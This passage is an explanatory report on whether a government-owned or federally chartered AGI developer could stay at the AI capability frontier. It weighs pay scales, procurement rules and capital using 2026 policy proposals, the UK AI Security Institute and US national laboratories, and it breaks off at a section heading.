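# Whether a public or chartered AGI developer could stay at the capability frontier

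## What a public or chartered AGI developer is, and what the frontier demands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most human mental work at least as well as people do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There is no agreed test for when a system qualifies. The organisations closest to building AGI are companies. In the United States, they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX in February 2026. No government-owned or federally chartered body builds models as capable as theirs, so the evidence on whether one could has to come from organisations that partly resemble such a body.

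A public developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models and is owned or mainly funded by one or more governments. A chartered developer is a corporation created or licensed by a special statute that fixes its purpose, powers and duties. Chartered developers can be public or private, and chartering an existing company is a much smaller step than founding a new one.

### Four legal forms

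Whether a public or chartered AGI developer could stay at the frontier depends a good deal on who sets its salaries, who approves its purchases and where its capital comes from.

A government agency is staffed by civil servants. An official pay scale sets their salaries by grade, and managers have little room to depart from it. The agency must buy things under legally binding procurement rules, which usually require an open tender and allow losing bidders to protest. The legislature usually funds the agency one year at a time, so its head generally cannot promise a chip supplier payment three years out.

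A contractor-run laboratory belongs to the state, but a university or firm manages it under contract and employs its staff. The contractor sets pay, within what the sponsoring department agrees to reimburse. It also makes purchases through a system the department has approved, though the largest orders need the department's consent. The legislature still provides the capital, so this arrangement loosens the rules on pay and purchasing but does little about the budget.

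A chartered corporation's freedom to set pay, buy goods and raise money depends on the statute that creates it. Its board normally sets pay, unless the statute imposes a cap. Congress can exempt it from ordinary procurement rules or leave them in place, and can let it borrow and keep its revenue or require it to seek funding every year. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, is the American example that advocates cite. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that Henry Ford bid in 1921 for the government's factories and dam site at Muscle Shoals, that Congress rejected the bid, and that the TVA later greatly expanded public control of the region's power. He reports calls for a similar public role in computing capacity, electricity and data, and in AI models for defence, codebreaking and nuclear fusion. His concern is concentrated private power, and his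 column does not address whether a TVA for AI would build good models.

A charter can also be a licence. On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, modelled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need the consent of Congress to operate, smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. OpenAI would then be a chartered private developer, with its management still setting pay and investors still providing the money. But the framework allows a company to own AI systems or AI infrastructure, not both, so a developer would presumably have to rent every data centre it trains in. It would also need federal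 approval before releasing a high-risk system. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, and it leaves "AI company" undefined. As an example of the harm she has in mind, her own article, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), opens with a 19-year-old who, by her account, died after turning to ChatGPT for advice on drugs.

A regulated utility is a private firm that the state gives a protected market in return for public control of its prices and service. Management sets pay and decides what to buy, and the regulator later decides which of those costs the firm may recover from customers. Investors supply the capital and earn whatever return the regulator permits.

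People who say that government could never build AGI are usually picturing a government agency, which is subject to all three constraints at once. The other forms exist largely because earlier governments faced the same constraints and used legislation or contracts to avoid some of them.

### Why the question is live in 2026

At the end of February 2026 the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent part of the weekend defending it in a question session on X, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). Futurism quoted Altman as saying that weekend that he had long thought it might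 be better if building AGI were "a government project". He also said that he obviously did not know, and that such a project did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software firm Palantir, put it more crudely, saying that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and snubs the military is asking for nationalisation.

By June, discussion had shifted from projects to shares in AI companies. President Trump told reporters on 5 June that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) also reports, at third hand through Reuters and the news site NOTUS, that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the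 US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that Altman was floating a plan for the leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed ten times that in his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time tax, payable in stock, equal to half the equity of every firm with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. The bill's text came out on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the fund at an estimated $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual dividend would come to $350 billion, which would provide the promised $1,000 or so for each American. The same article says the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

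Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump named Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", a federal committee that coordinates agencies. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter also has it consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, but none of these tasks involves training a model.

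The Trump administration has kept acquiring shares in companies. Around the start of December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cited a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, of 41 companies in which the administration has taken equity without approval from Congress. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers train on, may join them. Trump told the New York Post in November that it was "probably not too late" for a stake, though Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) found no sign of prior talks. Democrats are already discussing what they would do with the portfolio if they inherited it, as Mueller reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026). They won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues call the shape of their AI policy "as yet unclear" in *November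 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Some people want outright state ownership. Ackerman argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), saying that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and oligarchs should not hold it.

Nearly all of this concerns who owns shares, and a public shareholding does not make a developer public. The United States bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but Intel's management still decides what its engineers earn and which machines it buys, and most of its capital still comes from private investors and customers. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would change about as little. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that this is how it should be. He wants a ring-fenced fund to hold any such stake, with its votes capped or suspended and no special power over what models produce, so that a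 minister would have no means of directing a training run. Anthropic's plan is even further from public ownership, because it would put 5 percent of the company's shares into a fund that the company itself owns. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not yet said how the fund will be governed.

Sanders's bill is the hard case. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, published shortly before the bill was introduced, described a version in which the government would hold voting shares and half the board seats. With half the votes, the government could block decisions but not make them alone. The companies would still hire at market rates and buy as private firms do, so even here the everyday constraints of an agency would not apply. Raising capital might get harder because the board could deadlock,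 but that is a guess about how investors would react.

Critics of public stakes tend to conflate the two. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing, and rejects both. Adam Thierer, who wrote it, also fears for free speech and national competitiveness, but he says the most obvious danger is to competition and innovation, in part because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. That is a fair worry about soft stakes. Tad DeHaven of Cato has a similar worry about a government that regulates an industry while holding shares in some of its firms. But favouritism among private firms is a different problem from a public laboratory being unable to hire, and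 evidence of the first is little evidence of the second.

### The frontier and the lag behind it

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date, released or not. A developer's lag is the number of months between the day anyone first reaches a capability level and the day that developer reaches it.

To measure either one needs a common scale, and single tests make poor ones. A test hard enough to separate this year's models was hopeless for those of three years ago, and next year's models may all get full marks on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many tests. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the model's score on the test as

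score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so that a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores one half. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can solve for all the values together and place an old model and a new one on one line even if they never sat the same test. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, stands at 150, and Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is 167.

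The top score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year, according to two Epoch estimates that cover slightly different periods. At that rate, a developer 7 points behind the best model is roughly six months behind, and a developer whose training is held up for six months by a purchase falls about 7 points further behind. A public laboratory that improves steadily but more slowly than the frontier also falls further behind each year. If it starts level with the frontier and improves by 10 points a year while the frontier improves by 15, it will be 10 points, or eight months, behind after two years.

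The index understates how far outsiders are behind the best internal models. Epoch can place a model only once there are test results for it, which usually means after its release. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, credits unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic with settling hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Some of those results are still the companies' own claims, but nobody disputes that the systems exist. R Street's article mentions another example, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic judged too powerful for immediate public release. If, for illustration, the strongest internal model were four months ahead of the strongest public one, a developer that appeared six months behind would actually be ten months behind. The companies do not publish the true figure, and it changes with each release. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters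 anyone can download, have a separate lag.

### What frontier developers spend

The available figures on pay measure different things. The New York Times reported in July 2025 on a single offer Meta made to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The Wall Street Journal's December 2025 figure for OpenAI is an average over the whole staff. Business Insider's figures for Anthropic come from early 2025 visa filings, which list base salary but not shares.

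Figures for machines are firmer, except for how fast xAI built Colossus, its computing cluster in Memphis, because that account is xAI's own. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres by power draw, and Tom's Hardware added up the spending plans of four large technology companies after their first-quarter results. myMotherLode's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* gives the size of SpaceX's public share sale.

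| Item | Who | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's pay | Meta | About $250 million over four years, one offer, 2025 | New York Times |
| Staff pay in shares | OpenAI | About $1.5 million per employee on average, 2025 | Wall Street Journal |
| Base salary | Anthropic | $387,500 on average for 14 technical staff, 2025 | Business Insider |
| Cluster size | xAI, Colossus | 100,000 AI processors at first, later 200,000 | xAI |
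| Cluster size | xAI, Colossus 2 | About 946 megawatts, the largest in operation in September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Build time | xAI, Colossus | 122 days, then 92 days to double it | xAI |
| Yearly capital spending | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta | About $725 billion planned for 2026, up from $410 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Single share sale | SpaceX | $86 billion, June 2026 | myMotherLode |

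The Meta offer is an outlier, and a public body does not have to match it to function. Shares are harder to match. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion about a year later, so an employee's stock would have grown roughly fivefold in value, before dilution. An agency has no stock to give, and even doubling its salaries would not give employees the chance of a similar gain.

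The 122 days do not include constructing a building, because xAI put Colossus in a disused appliance factory. Environmental groups also accused the company of running gas turbines on the site without the required permits. Other firms had told xAI to expect 24 months. A public developer that took the full 24 would have fallen about 20 months behind xAI on that one project. At the current pace, that is about 24 points on the Epoch index, if the developer had no other machines to train on in the meantime. But a developer can rent compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, instead of waiting for a building.

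The federal government had spent about $10 billion on its entire equity portfolio by February 2026, according to a think-tank report that CBS News cites, and most of that went on Intel. SpaceX raised more than eight times as much in one share sale. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, according to Townhall. That is about a third of one percent of what the four technology companies plan to spend this year.

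The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because much of that $725 billion buys capacity for paying customers, which a public developer with no customers would not need. How much it could save is uncertain. Townhall repeats an unattributed estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run models for users. If that is right, a public developer without customers would still face most of the computing bill, and it would lack the revenue that helps private developers pay it.

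### The sceptic's argument

The case against a public developer at the frontier comes down to three premises.

1. Staying at the capability frontier takes scarce people, fast purchases and very large capital.
2. Public bodies supply these badly, because pay scales hold down salaries, procurement rules slow buying, and legislatures release money a year at a time.
3. A developer that falls behind loses its staff, who leave for the places with the strongest models, and loses its influence over how everyone else builds and uses AI.

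The first two claims imply that a public developer will fall behind. The third implies that it will keep falling further behind, since each departure slows the next model, and that there will no longer be a reason to have the developer.

The first premise looks solid as long as rivals are free to compete. It is weaker under a single national project, in which a country concentrates its frontier work in one government-directed effort, because the developer then has no domestic rivals to outbid. People assert the second premise far more often than they demonstrate it. Townhall, for example, calls the pace of federal agencies "glacial" without supporting the claim. The premise also generalises from government agencies to other kinds of organisation that differ from them on the very points in dispute. The third premise combines two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true.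 Researchers might stay at a trailing laboratory for its mission or its security, and a laboratory might keep its influence through law, or through access to other people's models, after its own fall behind. A laboratory at the frontier could also lack influence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, expects foreign customers to distrust any American AI company that Washington partly owns, however good its models are.

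No public AGI developer exists, so the evidence has to come from other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute, the American national laboratories and the TVA can be used to test the second premise on pay and purchasing, and Europe's planned laboratory can be used to test it on capital. The record of publicly funded language models shows how far they lagged behind the frontier and where their makers went afterwards. The Human Genome Project had a fast private competitor, whereas the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs kept competitors out, so comparing them helps show how much the first premise depends on rivalry. The best evidence on influence comes from private developers that slowed down for safety in 2026.

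## The UK AI Security Institute: paying researchers inside a civil service

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to being a government agency staffed by frontier AI researchers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its current name in February 2025. Its staff test the most capable models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute is evidence only about recruitment, because its staff do not build frontier models. It hires from the same small pool of people as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it is part of a government department. If official pay scales keep such people out of public service, the institute should struggle to recruit them.

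### What a researcher earns

Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical allowance". The allowance is extra salary that staff can spend as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000. Until at least the spring of 2026, the top level had a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, as listed in the institute's *Research Scientist* advert. By August the institute had raised the base at every level and cut the allowance by the same amount. The newer figures below come from its *Expression of Interest* advert.

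| Level | Earlier base | New base | New allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The totals are the same as in JobLeads' April 2025 advert, *Technical Engagement Lead*, so inflation has been reducing the ceiling's real value for more than a year while private pay has risen sharply.

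The allowance exists because a civil servant's grade fixes their base salary. Without it, a department that wanted to pay one researcher far more than the grade allows would have to promote that person into senior management or raise pay for everyone in that grade. The government has a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff, but the institute excludes its research posts from it, saying they need deep expertise in frontier AI safety. Levels 6 and 7, the two highest, have the same base salary, so only the allowance rises between them.

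The government also contributes 28.97 percent of each employee's base salary to their pension, but nothing on the allowance. At the top level it contributes about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the full £145,000 counted. The adverts give no reason for excluding the allowance, but the likely one is cost. The standard civil service pension is a defined benefit scheme, which promises a retirement income based on pensionable pay, so counting the allowance would commit the government to larger payments for decades. An allowance outside the pension costs nothing once the researcher leaves. The 2026 change did benefit staff at the top level, because the higher base adds about £1,700 a year to the government's pension contribution.

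This is very good pay by public-sector standards. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert offers £44,620 for an ordinary civil service post in its personnel team, and a top researcher earns more than three times that. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised research associate posts in London that August at £45,505 to £51,465. A researcher choosing between the two would roughly double their salary by joining the AI Security Institute.

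Frontier developers in the United States pay researchers far more than the institute does. The New York Times, which visited the institute in May 2026, put its £145,000 pay ceiling at about $195,000. That is half the average base salary in Anthropic's visa filings and about an eighth of what OpenAI's average employee received in shares alone. London jobs may pay less than American ones, but the newspaper found that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. The ceiling does not apply to the institute's senior leaders.

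The institute's managers still consider the problem unsolved. The personnel post is meant to develop "non-standard reward approaches" and work on retention, both of which the advert calls top priorities for the director and chief technology officer.

### Hiring without open competition

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. In practice, a department advertises the post publicly, assesses every applicant against the same criteria and appoints the best. For the personnel post, applicants submit a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Those who pass the first sift have a half-hour conversation, a structured interview with an exercise, and finally a panel of senior civil servants. The interviewers assess set behaviours, including "Seeing the Big Picture".

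A strong machine-learning researcher can have another job before the civil service hiring process ends. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates that process, says in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that people in this field normally expect to go from application to their first day in about a week.

Section 12 of the same law, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The institute approached the Commission in 2024, and its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded with a pilot of "Class Approvals", which allowed the institute to hire a small number of people without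 open competition, as long as the type of role and the method of recruitment stayed within set limits.

Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, the institute had to report on its use of the exceptions, and the Commission checked that it kept to the conditions. The Commission also publishes every exception it approves for senior posts (Pay Band 2 and above). It describes exceptions as a way to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so they are a poor basis for a permanent workforce.

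The pilot went well enough for the Civil Service Commission to expand it, raise the department's allowance of exceptions and offer the same arrangement to other organisations. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, said it let the institute compete for people in demand worldwide. But the Commission does not say how many people were hired or how long each hire took, and both parties had reason to present the pilot as a success. The pilot did not replace ordinary hiring, and the research scientist advert still included the standard promise of fair and open competition.

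Security vetting can also delay or prevent a hire. The institute can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and will sponsor their visas, but the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Many of the institute's posts need no such clearance. A public developer would probably need to clear a much larger share of its staff, because it would have model weights to protect from foreign intelligence services. The residence rule would then exclude many of the best foreign candidates for their first two years in the country.

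### Staff and budget

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times gives "roughly 100 employees", but this probably counts only technical staff, since the institute also has policy and operations teams. A government body thus added about 90 technical specialists in roughly three years while paying a fraction of the market rate.

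They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the first chief scientist, had led research teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, interim director for part of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Some recruits were much younger, such as Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. After Harvard, he joined the institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

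Published budget figures range from £66 million to £360 million, mainly because some are yearly and others are not. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives £66 million per financial year. Mint reports the same figure alongside a £240 million grant from 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. The New York Times gives £360 million without specifying the period it covers, but this is probably the total the government has committed since 2023. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. No period is given for that sum either, so it is unclear how much the yearly budget will rise.

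Even the lowest figure, £66 million, leaves plenty of room for salaries. A hundred researchers at the very top level would cost about £16.7 million a year including pensions, a quarter of that budget. Doubling all their salaries would raise the total to about £31 million. The rest must also cover computing, grants and other staff, but the institute could probably afford to pay far more than it does. Its salaries are limited by how much a government will let a civil servant earn, so a larger budget would not raise them.

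### Who has left

Several of the institute's best-known people left their posts in 2026. Irving, who had started in April 2024, moved back to California to found a non-profit that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, that the job had been his favourite so far and that he would stay on as an adviser. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September, also for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, is no longer research director. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk, now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit,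 according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

None of these people is known to have joined a frontier developer, which is some evidence against the fear that public bodies merely train staff for industry. But they are a handful of senior people, and the government doesn't announce when a junior engineer leaves for a company like Anthropic. People also tend not to give money as their reason for leaving. The turnover rate among the other hundred or so staff would be much better evidence, but the institute doesn't publish it.

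The work may be driving some people out. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a Financial Times report from September 2026 that several of the institute's staff had gone on sick leave with stress. The report's sources blamed both tight deadlines for testing unreleased models and fear of what the models could do. One former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar complaints, so a public employer may be no more stressful, but it has less money to compensate people for the stress.

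### The American centre

The United States has a counterpart inside the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The article calls the centre tiny but gives neither a headcount nor salaries. At the British pay ceiling, $10 million would employ about 50 people, with nothing left for computers, and federal rules cap what the centre can pay them.

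The US centre lost two directors in 2026. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc reported in July (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the White House was planning to take three more senior officials from the centre. The Associated Press mentions other departures but does not say how many. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

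Low pay cannot explain why a director was fired within days, and nothing suggests that it explains Fall's resignation. The difference from Britain looks at least as political as it is financial. Three prime ministers from two parties have backed the British institute, while the American centre has changed its name, leaders and lines of authority in quick succession. But Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the British institute's parent department in the summer of 2026. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, had warned that any such reorganisation takes twelve months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. Testers can keep working through a reorganisation if companies keep sending them models, but a developer might have to wait for a new ministry to approve its next training run.

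### Why people accept less, and whether thousands would

Irving gave the fullest account of his motives in *Why I joined AISI*, written soon after he joined. He wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate so that competition did not always favour speed. Few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so he expected to have more influence there than on a safety team at a company. All but one of the people he consulted agreed with him. He also mentioned feeling relieved, because safety work at a developer also speeds up AI in general. He thought that trade-off was often worth making, but had found it uncomfortable.

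The institute's adverts make a similar offer, with direct lines to the prime minister's office, early access to unreleased models and research free of product pressure. Some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", according to the New York Times. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the newspaper reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A public developer that applied the same rule would have to ask many recruits from private laboratories to sell their shares before starting work.

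Many of these motives might not survive in an organisation that builds AGI. The relief Irving describes would disappear first, because a public developer would be speeding up AI by design. SBS's *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들* cites a Financial Times count of more than twelve senior researchers who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over safety in two years. They look like natural recruits for a public body, though some presumably object to building such systems at all, whoever owns the laboratory.

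Influence does not grow with headcount. A hundred specialists can brief ministers and see their advice used within weeks, whereas the three-thousandth engineer at a public developer would be doing the same work as an engineer at Google, such as debugging a data pipeline. The institute's early access to several companies' models also depends on not competing with them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* shows that even now this access is voluntary and subject to American wishes.

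A public developer could, however, give researchers better access than the institute does. Irving conceded when he left that some research is still easiest to do inside a company, because it needs very large training runs or full access to the internals of the best models. A public developer would have both as long as its models were among the best. It could also attract people who believe AGI should belong to the public but have no interest in testing other people's products, though no such employer exists yet, so their number can't be measured.

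A public or chartered developer would also need far more people than the institute. With only a hundred specialists to recruit, the institute can choose those who mind the pay cut least. If the developer needed 3,000, to take a round figure, each further recruit is likely to care less about the mission and more about pay. Short stays would make recruitment harder still. If everyone stayed two years, roughly as long as Irving was a full-time employee, the institute would have to replace 50 specialists a year and the developer 1,500. The institute already counts retention among its main worries, even at its smaller size.

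So a public developer would probably have to pay most of its staff close to the market rate. If that meant $1.5 million a year each, OpenAI's average stock compensation, 3,000 people would cost $4.5 billion a year. That is less than 1 percent of what the four big technology companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. A government able to pay for frontier computing could afford it, but the British institute's present rules would not allow that level of pay.

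## American national laboratories and the Tennessee Valley Authority: ways round federal pay and buying rules

An American agency would have the same trouble with pay as the British institute, and it could need a year or more to buy a large computer. Congress has exempted some federal bodies from parts of the federal pay and buying rules. The Energy Department's laboratories hire and buy through private contractors, and the Tennessee Valley Authority sets salaries under its own statute. Neither builds frontier models, but their record shows how much such exemptions help in practice.

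### The federal pay cap and its exceptions

Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, a table of 15 grades with ten steps each, plus a supplement for local labour costs. The law caps the total at the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate table for senior political appointees. That salary is $197,200, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) from OPM, the federal personnel office. The British institute's ceiling of £145,000 is worth almost the same.

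The cap also flattens pay just below it. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the nuclear regulator's staff in Dallas, lists $197,200 for each of the last three steps of grade 15. Without the cap, the last step would pay about $209,000. Around San Francisco, where the local supplement is larger, eight of the ten steps pay the same amount. A scientist there could spend most of a career in grade 15 and get a raise only when the cap goes up, as it did by 1 percent in 2026.

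Agencies can pay a few people more. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists a maximum salary of $228,000 for senior scientific posts at agencies with a certified system for appraising staff. For a post it considers critical, an agency can ask for a salary of up to $253,100, and anything higher needs the president's approval. An employee's total pay for the year, including bonuses, is also capped, usually at $253,100.

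Replacing the 15 grades with broad pay bands does not raise the cap either. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, uses five bands for some of its staff. Its *Special Pay Tables* (2026) list a maximum of $197,200 for the highest band.

Congress has made larger exceptions for whole professions. Doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs can earn up to $400,000, and the main bank regulators have set their own pay scales since 1989 to compete with banks for staff. Congress could do the same for AI researchers, but even the doctors' limit is slightly above the average base salary in Anthropic's 2025 visa filings.

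### How an agency buys a computer

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs most agency purchases. An agency that wanted an AI cluster would first write down what the machine must do, research the market and confirm that Congress had provided the money. It would then announce the purchase, normally at least 15 days before requesting offers, and give firms at least 30 days to respond to the request. Officials would score the offers against published criteria, perhaps negotiate with the strongest bidders, choose one and explain the decision to the losing bidders.

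A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A protest within a few days of the award normally freezes the contract until the GAO rules, which can take 100 days. The agency can override the freeze if the need is urgent. About half of protesters in fiscal year 2024 got some form of relief, often because the agency agreed to redo part of its decision.

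For Defense Department contracts of $50 million or more, the GAO found that the median time from request to award rose from 185 days in 2019 to 255 in 2022. For smaller contracts, it fell from 36 days to 29. These figures leave out the work done before the request. *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a planning guide from one military office, Marine Corps Installations West, allows 365 days for a purchase above $50 million, counting from the day the office accepts the paperwork.

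Buying computers used to be even slower. In a sample that the GAO examined in 1995, computer contracts of $25 million or more took 669 days on average, but many of them needed a second agency's approval, a requirement Congress abolished the following year. Today, a 255-day award followed by a 100-day protest would take almost a year, in which time the capability frontier advances about 14 points on the Epoch index.

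Renting compute would not necessarily be quicker. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and in October 2019 it chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it first asked for bids. JEDI was an unusually bad case, but a public developer that rented its compute would need a contract of about this size, and losing bidders would have just as much reason to sue.

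Other transaction agreements avoid much of this. Congress allows certain agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, to sign them for research and prototypes without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides negotiate terms much as companies do, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without another competition. The Pentagon used such agreements in 2025 to buy work from OpenAI and Anthropic, for up to $200 million each. A competitor can still challenge an agency's right to use one, as Oracle did successfully in 2018 over a cloud-computing deal. An agency could plausibly call its first training cluster a prototype, but it would have more trouble justifying that description for its fourth.

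### Laboratories that hire through contractors

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, an arrangement that goes back to Los Alamos in the Second World War. The University of Chicago manages Argonne through a subsidiary. The University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, manage Oak Ridge together. A consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel manages Lawrence Livermore, in California.

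The General Schedule does not apply to the contractors' employees. Each contractor compares its salaries with those of similar employers and proposes a pay plan. The department approves the plan, yearly payroll growth and top managers' pay, and then reimburses the cost. In 2025, a general federal limit on what a contractor can charge for one employee was about $670,000, more than three times the civil service cap. A contractor can pay more than that out of its own fee.

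The laboratories use little of this freedom for their AI staff. Livermore's 2025 advertisements for experienced machine-learning researchers offered roughly $150,000 to $225,000, even though the laboratory is within commuting distance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The top of that range was no higher than the civil-service pay ceiling for a senior scientist. The likely reasons are that higher pay for AI researchers would leave less of a fixed appropriation for everything else, and that a director who tripled their pay would have to justify the raise to the laboratory's several thousand physicists and engineers.

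Solid evidence of losses to AI developers is as scarce here as at the British institute. Some senior managers have moved to the laboratories' suppliers. Thomas Zacharia directed Oak Ridge until 2022 and now handles public partnerships at the chipmaker AMD. Trish Damkroger once led computing at Livermore and now runs the supercomputer business at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The two companies together built Oak Ridge's newest machine. But two managers' moves are weak evidence about whether people who train models would leave, and weapons scientists may stay for work that they can't legally do anywhere else.

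The contractors' separate purchasing systems also spare them one source of delay, because losing bidders generally cannot take a protest to the GAO.

### El Capitan

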